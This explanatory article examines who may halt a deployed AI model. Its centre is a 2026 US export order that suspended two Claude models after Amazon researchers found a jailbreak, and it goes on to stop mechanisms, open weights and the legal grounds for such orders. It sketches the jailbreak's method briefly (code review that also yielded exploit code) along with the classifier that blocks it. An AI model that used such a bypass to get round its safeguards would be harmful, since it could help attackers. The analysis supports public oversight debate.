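# Who may interrupt a deployed AI model, and on what grounds

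## What it means to interrupt a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people or software are using, even if the only users are staff of the company that made it. Interrupting it means making all or part of its service unavailable to people who could use it before. This can range from a filter that refuses one type of question to the withdrawal of a product from every customer. Much of the current argument over who may do this dates from 12 June 2026. On that day Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone after the US Commerce Department barred it from supplying them to foreign nationals (Fortune, 2026). Companies like Anthropic, which train models and usually also run them, are called laboratories.

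### How a hosted model reaches its users

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but most users have neither. When someone types a question into Claude or ChatGPT, the text travels to a data centre, where servers loaded with the weights compute a reply (a step called inference) and send it back. Other companies' software does the same through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Users therefore lose access to the model as soon as the servers stop responding. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a "kill switch" in this setting means that a company disables or throttles a number of technical processes.

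Users can reach a model through the laboratory's own servers or through cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Who operates the machines varies between cloud arrangements, and this matters most for stopping a model. When Fable 5 launched, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered it through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. For Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Amazon copies the model provider's software into accounts that Amazon's own staff control and the provider cannot access. On that description, Anthropic cannot itself shut off a Claude model on Bedrock, and in June it had to ask AWS to do so. AWS told customers in a notice, which survives in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that they had lost service because Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions.

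Microsoft's cloud, Azure, works the other way round for Claude. Anthropic runs the service itself, either on Azure's machines or on its own, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. But Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ (2026) pointed out in a report on European customers who care about the difference. So the company able to stop a model can change from one model to the next within a single cloud. (Where Anthropic's service runs on Azure hardware, Microsoft could presumably also cut it off as the owner of the machines.)

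Firms that build products on a model can also remove it from those products. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, lets programmers choose among models from several laboratories. On 12 June GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot and left the other Claude models in place. GitHub's business customers also control access, because Fable 5 is off by default and their administrators must turn it on before employees can select it.

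Each of these parties can cut off service only to those who depend on it. An administrator can cut off one firm, GitHub can cut off Copilot's users, and Amazon can cut off Bedrock. A company that only uses software with a model inside it has very little control over the model. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that such companies lack the technical means to reach into the model, so some now ask their vendors for a contractual right to stop it.

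A model can be taken down quickly across all the platforms that offer it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on halting AI systems that are already running, cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Service was restored in stages. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model was to return to the company's own platform on 1 July, and then to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

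### Degrees of interruption

Drawing on incident response in cybersecurity, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sort a developer's options into five groups in *Deployment Corrections*: limits on particular users, frequency of use, capabilities, and permitted purposes, plus full shutdown. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a shorter scale for cloud platforms, from slowing access to terminating the platform. Combining the two and dividing them a little more finely gives seven degrees of interruption, listed here from the mildest.

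1. Blocking one kind of request. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, to catch one reported technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards; an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests instead.
2. Suspending one account. OpenAI may lock a user out of ChatGPT for a time after a request for child sexual abuse material, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*.
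3. Slowing the service. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company cuts the number of prompts per hour after political operatives use its model to destabilise a small country.
4. Closing a region or a group of users. From 12 November 2026 Anthropic barred Russian-controlled companies from Claude wherever their employees sit, including through clouds and resellers, according to a Russian news report, m24.ru's *Baza*.
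5. Withdrawing one model. Anthropic did this twice over on 12 June, with Fable 5 and with Mythos 5, and kept the rest of its range running.
6. Withdrawing all of a company's models. *Beyond Training* has the nearest thing to this at the top of its ladder, the termination of a platform under specified catastrophic conditions.
7. Ordering deletion. O'Brien and colleagues include the destruction of the model and its associated components under full shutdown.

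The examples of slowing the service, withdrawing everything and deletion come from plans and thought experiments, while the other examples are real events. Deletion is permanent, whereas a laboratory can reverse every other measure on the list for as long as the weights exist. Deletion would also destroy evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

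The list ranks measures by how much of the service they remove, which is a poor guide to how badly they affect any one user. Late in 2026 OpenAI closed the account of Real America's Voice, an American television network, for alleged election interference. The network's staff had been using ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding. OpenAI then restored the account, called the closure a mistake and apologised, according to RedState's *So It Begins* (2026), a partisan account sympathetic to the network. Closing one account was about as small an interruption as OpenAI could make, but the network lost the whole service, and its vice president said it had received no warning.

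A stop also cannot be narrower than the developer's tools allow. The June directive covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to prepare more selective tools in advance to avoid this sort of problem. In their scenario, the company exempts emergency services and energy firms from the slowdown because it already has a list of them.

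Targeted tools also have drawbacks. Anthropic says its new classifier succeeds against the technique in question over 99% of the time, but that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When users regained access to Fable 5 in July, the service was therefore slightly more restrictive than before.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of this assumes that a few companies control the servers that hold the weights. Some laboratories instead publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence by a large group of experts, states that after publication there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take the files down. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user will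 find a copy that somebody has posted elsewhere or kept on a disk.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as an example of an irreversible release. At the time, the model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

Even the mildest degrees of interruption fail for open models. A laboratory that hosts its own model can push a new filter to every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open model depends on people installing the update. Many would rather have fewer filters. *Open Technical Problems* counts thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. The publisher may not even learn that a stop is needed, because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, there is no central point for observing how people use the downloaded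 copies. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their scheme and called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

Once a model's weights are public, a stop can still reach the sites that distribute the files and the companies that run the model for paying customers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that publishing weights does not give everyone the full capability, because running a large model at scale takes specialised computing that is mostly in centralised clusters and costs more than most people can pay. Pressure on the operators of those clusters could therefore limit how widely an open model runs, though it would do little to stop one person from running a copy on a good machine. The same paper warns that networks that spread the computation over many private computers might remove this point of control too, and developers were already working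 on such networks in 2025.

### Events that look like interruptions

Pausing a training run halts work on a model that nobody is using yet, so no user loses anything. Shelving or delaying a release is similar. *The Law of Stop* cites Guardian reports that OpenAI staggered the release of a new model in June 2026 after a request from the Trump administration, then brought it out in July. People waited for the model, but nobody had to give it up. The distinction is slightly less clear when a laboratory's own staff already work with an unreleased model, because taking it away from them interrupts a small deployment.

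Planned retirement is harder to distinguish from an interruption, because it also removes a model from people who rely on it. It differs in the notice given and the reason. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that six models would leave Copilot on 1 September and named a replacement for each. Users had a month to move, and GitHub did not claim in the notice that the old models were dangerous. The kind of interruption that people dispute comes at short notice, or against the wishes of the users or the laboratory, and is usually justified by a claim of harm.

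Faults can also disrupt a model's service without anyone deciding to interrupt it. On 30 July, Fable 5 became unreliable in Copilot because of a problem at an upstream provider, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026). A programmer in the middle of a task might not have been able to tell this from the events of June.

### Who reports, who decides, who acts, who reviews

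People who argue about stopping models often conflate four jobs: reporting a danger, deciding whether to stop the model, stopping it, and reviewing the decision afterwards. In routine moderation, one company does all four. For example, OpenAI's systems detect a forbidden request, OpenAI suspends the account and enforces the suspension, and a user who objects appeals to OpenAI while the account stays locked.

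In June 2026 the jobs fell to different parties. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had written a report on a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the report later came to the government's attention. The government made the decision, and Anthropic, AWS and GitHub carried it out. Amazon thus employed the people who found the flaw and also cut off customers, but it had no formal power to make the decision. As far as Anthropic describes it, the government also handled the review. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted its order on 30 June. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report incidents and carry out orders, the Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decisions, and a federal appeals court could review them.

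Distinguishing the jobs involved in an interruption prevents some bad inferences. A cloud company that revokes access on request has not thereby endorsed the reasons for the request. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw has a strong claim to be heard, but a right to decide requires a further argument. A company may also comply with an order it disagrees with. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was obeying the order but thought it was wrong.

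### The claimants and their two disputes

According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), no single party controls frontier AI, but several each have some means of control. The laboratory has the most direct means, since it runs the servers or can ask those who do. Five other parties also claim a say.

Outside evaluators, who test models and safeguards, say that a serious enough finding should start the process of stopping a model. Regulators claim the power to order a stop under a statute that sets the conditions. Courts can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, when a party with a legal grievance asks for one. The laboratory's home government claims the right to act for national security, using existing powers such as export control. Foreign governments claim authority over what reaches people in their territory, even when the company and its servers are elsewhere.

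Few of them deny that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model. In its statement protesting the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The company objected to the evidence and procedure behind the order. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". But such a process takes time, during which a model that may be dangerous stays available.

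The other dispute is over the losses a stop causes. It first affects customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong and some of whom have built their own products on the model. The laboratory also loses revenue and reputation. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a company that pulls a model early, out of caution, may fall behind competitors that leave theirs running. If the cautious company bears the whole loss, it has a reason to wait for more proof than it would otherwise want.

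## The home government's claim on national security grounds

The US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It acted within a day of hearing about a possible danger, and Anthropic disputed that danger the same evening. The order raises the factual question of how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was and the legal question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a person in another country.

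### From release to shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime, which David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had opposed.

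A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. A member of the public who got past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have access to something close to Mythos.

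According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew the release was coming. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim, also from a source close to the company, that Anthropic gave notice several times and officials did not object.

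On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. An official said the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. This demand was informal, and the models were still running when the deadline passed. The legal order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

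Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. He wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. The requirement would last until further notice, and the letter explained how to apply for a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

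The order's terms left Americans inside the United States free to use both models. To keep serving them, however, Anthropic would have had to establish where each user was and whether that user was a citizen or lawful resident. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their legal status, so Anthropic could not tell a Canadian student in Boston from her American roommate. By about 10 p.m., every user had lost access to Fable 5.

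### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that, and Commerce removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that an annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply those institutions, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

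On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that screened for Amazon's technique.

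Anthropic made promises in exchange. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports Lutnick as saying that the company had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic said more specifically that it would give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Its staff would work alongside the government's testers. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them read its threat reports before publication, and set aside teams and computing power for joint research. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

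Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

These undertakings go beyond repairing one flaw because they cover models that Anthropic has not yet built. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over access to the model, even though no export control gave it that influence any longer.

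### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Sacks gave the administration's account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had tested Fable 5 and found a way through the guardrails between the consumer model and the unrestricted one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the government warned Anthropic and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes Sacks's description of the flaw as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

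Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote on 12 June that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, and that the flaws it found were few, minor and already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned.

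Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and says that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The argument is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. If a Chinese model gives the same answer, withholding Fable 5 does not keep that answer from Chinese military intelligence.

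The comparison, if accurate, shows that nobody needed Fable 5 to do what Amazon's researchers did. It does not show what the same technique might have made Fable 5 do on harder code, where weaker models would be expected to fall behind. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but that claim also rests on the company's testing of its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, which is a reason for some caution.

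The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal differ less than they seem to. Anthropic kept the models running until the order arrived, and said the same day that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. That fits Sacks's account reasonably well. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access, and that the company was "overly confident". But if the Anthropic source is right about the 1 p.m. call, the company had an hour and a half to act and no details of the flaw. Anthropic later produced a fix in under three weeks, so it was able to repair the flaw, but it probably could not have done so that afternoon.

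Anthropic reports that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards, old and new, were "extraordinarily strong". This does not settle the matter, because it is an interested party's one-line summary of a government body's opinion. Anthropic gives no test results and does not say when CAISI tested the old safeguards.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order had rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI. CAISI had a good opinion of the old safeguards, but if it supplied the evaluation behind the order, it may have judged that even the best safeguards in the industry were too weak for a model with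 Mythos's abilities. S&P Global's account does not have Kessler describing any finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reasoning.

### The legal theory step by step

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Ordinarily it assigns items to published categories, and companies check their products against the list. BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The duty applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need. The US government has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), they usually concern dealings with particular customers and often precede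 a broader public rule. The article describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

A letter still needs a legal ground, and Lutnick gave two, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's wording about diversion comes from this provision. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives the risk finding some factual basis, because the models reportedly have offensive abilities. But Lutnick applied a provision about specific countries to every foreign person in the world, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

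The government might reply that a foreign intelligence officer can pose as a customer from anywhere, so a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. According to Semafor, US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the idea of diversion better than Amazon's jailbreak does, because it is about who has access to the model rather than what any user can extract from it.

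The other ground is a provision of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process in 4817(b)(2)(B). Kessler told the House in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through. That works as an answer about letters in general, but the members had asked the narrower question of whether Commerce may treat a product as an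 emerging technology without following the statute's steps for identifying one.

Commerce must also specify what it is controlling. The law defines "technology" roughly as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter named two models but did not identify any item for which they are necessary. Commerce would also be treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as technology for the first time.

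The deemed export rule extends the controls to people inside the United States. It applies to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The Commerce Department needed this rule to reach foreign nationals in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. For people abroad, the department relied on the ordinary meaning of an export, which is sending or taking an item out of the country.

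### Whether a prompt exports anything

If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, she receives text, while the model's weights, design and source code stay on the server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that access to a capability crosses the border here, but possession of the technology does not. Export law has traditionally dealt with possession.

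In three advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside the export controls so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. It reasoned that the provider of a computing service sends the customer no controlled item. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release of the technology in it, and that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Fable 5 and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model. If they are not a release, Commerce had no power to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States.

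Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House in January 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The bill is some evidence for their view, but legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers that already exist.

The cloud comparison is also imperfect. A company that rents computing power gets back the results of its own program, whereas a person who prompts Fable 5 may get something she could not have made herself. Commerce will probably build on this difference by arguing that access can lead to possession, because a rival that asks enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, and gain much of the original's ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek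 do this to its models.

Harvard Law Review answers with another comparison from the regulations. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which is close to unreadable. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a chat window one.

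The reply seems right for ordinary users. It is weaker for someone who sends millions of automated queries, because the drafters chose to exclude object code and nobody wrote a similar exclusion for model answers. Even then, the argument would justify limiting bulk queries but not cutting off the programmer in Toronto, who asked one question.

Rozenshtein instead separates three things that Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave the servers, so a control on them would apply only to foreign employees who handle them. Outputs are a more promising basis for the government. If Fable 5 outputs instructions for building or operating a controlled cyberattack tool, the text could count as information necessary for that tool's development or use, and it is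 clearly released because it reaches the user.

This theory covers only some of the models' answers. A bread recipe is not controlled technology, whoever receives it, and neither is most code review. To justify banning all foreign access because some outputs are dangerous, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block those outputs. Rozenshtein makes this point, and the legal question then depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter names the two models and does not mention outputs. The outputs in question did not yet exist when he wrote it.

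It is unclear whether other powers would have worked better. The Treasury has already used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from that act, and a model's answers may well qualify. Anthropic might even have had an exemption under the export rules themselves, which exclude software already widely available to the public.

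The June order's broadest restrictions therefore seem to rest on weak authority. A control on the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected almost no users of Fable 5.

### The case for the government

The case for letting the home government decide rests on what it knows, how fast it can act and what it is responsible for. A weak statutory basis does not show that it is the wrong body to decide, because Congress could pass a stronger statute.

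Officials may hold intelligence that they cannot share with a laboratory. For example, a foreign service might be preparing to attack a type of industrial equipment that contains a flaw Anthropic rates as minor. Amazon's researchers could show that a bypass exists and Anthropic could measure how often it works, but neither could connect the flaw to the planned attack. Lutnick said he feared diversion to foreign military intelligence, and judging that risk often requires secret material. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not fully address his concern, because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

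The government also moved quickly. Lutnick's letter came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call, and a statutory process with notice and hearings would have taken far longer. Delay matters because a government that stops a harmless model can later restore access to it, as Commerce did after 18 days, but it can't recover an exploit that somebody has already copied.

The government is also responsible for defence. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. This is probably the best argument for a temporary stop. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a pause is useful if it lets defenders use the model first. Anthropic has no duty to protect federal networks and cannot schedule their repair. The worry is reasonable given Anthropic's own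 claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Sacks could also point out that officials asked first and issued an order only after Anthropic declined. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment.

These are good reasons for a home government to have some power to stop a model. They support the June order less well, because that order sorted people by nationality and location. If the aim was to protect American systems until engineers had repaired them, an American criminal was as much of a threat as a foreign one, but the order still allowed him to use Fable 5. He lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality and so withdrew the model from everyone. Officials had spent the morning asking for a full withdrawal, and they had one by evening, although the order did not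 require it.

### Objections to the order

Within three weeks, officials gave several accounts of what would end the suspension. One told Axios on 12 June that the government first had to harden its own defences. Sacks wrote the next day that Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick pointed to progress in the talks and new safeguards on 26 June, and to commitments about future models on 30 June. Anthropic could meet some of these conditions itself, but it could not control how fast the government secured its networks. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless", and the four House members asked for what was missing: the criteria for lifting the requirement, a timeline, and the name of whoever would decide.

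Secrecy is only a partial defence here, because the government can publish a threshold even if it must hide its evidence that a model has crossed it. Mayer Brown suggests that, under the existing rules, BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and then publish a control in a holding category known as 0Y521. Every laboratory would then know the threshold. For evidence that must stay secret, the House members offered to arrange a classified meeting.

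The charge that the order singled out Anthropic is harder to assess. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it and recalled that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out. Officials had no reported plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable cyber abilities. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the quarrel with the Pentagon. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) was willing to believe him but thought that the mistrust on all sides must have influenced the decision.

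An administration official gave Axios a different reason for the focus on one company. The official said other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This and Anthropic's finding that weaker models reproduced Amazon's result can both be true, because the official was talking about what the underlying model can do without safeguards, and Anthropic about what one jailbreak had actually let out. By the official's test, a small weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model may matter more than a large one in those of a weak model. That test is defensible, but applying it here depends mainly on how much of Mythos's capability the jailbreak exposed, and the government has published nothing on this to counter Anthropic's denial.

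Two further facts suggest that the order was not simply revenge. The alarm came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and from other companies. The government also put pressure on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request. However, OpenAI received a request before its public launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own. The evidence does not establish that officials acted out of spite, but because they used a private letter with no published threshold, they have little evidence to support their denials.

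Another complaint is that even if a court stretched the law far enough to apply, it would suit this purpose badly, because nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order shut out allied governments and companies, as well as foreign nationals living in the United States, although Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries. It also covered the company's foreign researchers until 26 June. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that some of them may have been best placed to repair the flaw.

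The power also lets the government press companies to cooperate before a release, although Trump's executive order had made that cooperation voluntary. Asked in July how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stayed outside the process, and that companies now knew this. One person familiar with the June events had already called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the administration was now making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

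Kessler told the same hearing that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. The argument has some merit, since a letter that binds one company for 18 days burdens the industry less, at least on paper, than a permanent licensing system would. Just Security is also probably right that a government that does not want general safety rules for AI has few options apart from one-off orders. But such a letter also burdens every other laboratory, because each has to guess what would lead the government to send it one.

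### New rules and later uses, to December 2026

"Is informed" letters are confidential, so the public record cannot show whether Commerce has sent another one about a model. The new controls it announced in 2026 concern hardware. On 15 November, BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

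The rule deals with companies that cannot legally buy certain American chips but rent time on them abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the data centre. If a data centre in Malaysia, for example, starts to serve such customers after the chips are delivered, its operator must ask for authorisation then.

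The November rule seems to give only limited support to the theory behind the June order. In it, BIS claims some power over remote access without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, which has still not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the old guidance on cloud computing, and doubts whether BIS has the authority for all of it. But the rule depends on chips that an American exporter has physically sent abroad, and nothing comparable leaves the country when a server in the United States answers a prompt. The rule does come close to covering models in one respect. WilmerHale warns that suppliers may have to ask whether a data centre's customer is training models for a restricted company or providing models to one.

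The rule also has its own "is informed" clause. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS may tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items because of the risk that they will end up in such a data centre. This gives BIS another use for individual letters, but this time under a published rule with a 60-day public comment period.

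In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration measure that would have put model weights on the control list. BIS had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rescission removes the category that would have best suited a control on models.

Congress was also concentrating on chips at the end of the year. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three export measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. All three concern chips or the machines that make them. Bills that would give the government explicit power over models were less advanced. House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let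 Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, under a Republican president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation that both parties support but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

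## The laboratory's claim to decide

In June, Commerce restricted two models by nationality. Anthropic could not sort its users that way, so the restriction stopped the models for everyone. A laboratory that decides for itself can choose a restriction that its own tools can carry out. It also knows more about the model than anyone else and can act sooner, and its customers have agreed by contract that it may cut them off. These are good reasons to leave the decision with the laboratory, so long as it is willing to stop a model that earns it money.

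### What the laboratory knows and how fast it can act

An outsider who reads a report like Amazon's learns that a jailbreak works. The laboratory can also search its records for other people who have tried the technique, test it on harder tasks and find out which safeguard failed. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 flaw depends on this kind of knowledge. Its classifiers block harmful requests and also a band of requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon technique got into the margin but not past it. Someone who sees only that a blocked request went through cannot tell this from a serious breach. (An outsider also has to take Anthropic's word for where the margin ends.)

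A laboratory can also act within minutes. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. The system can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of an OpenAI post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI built the control into the servers that run its models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

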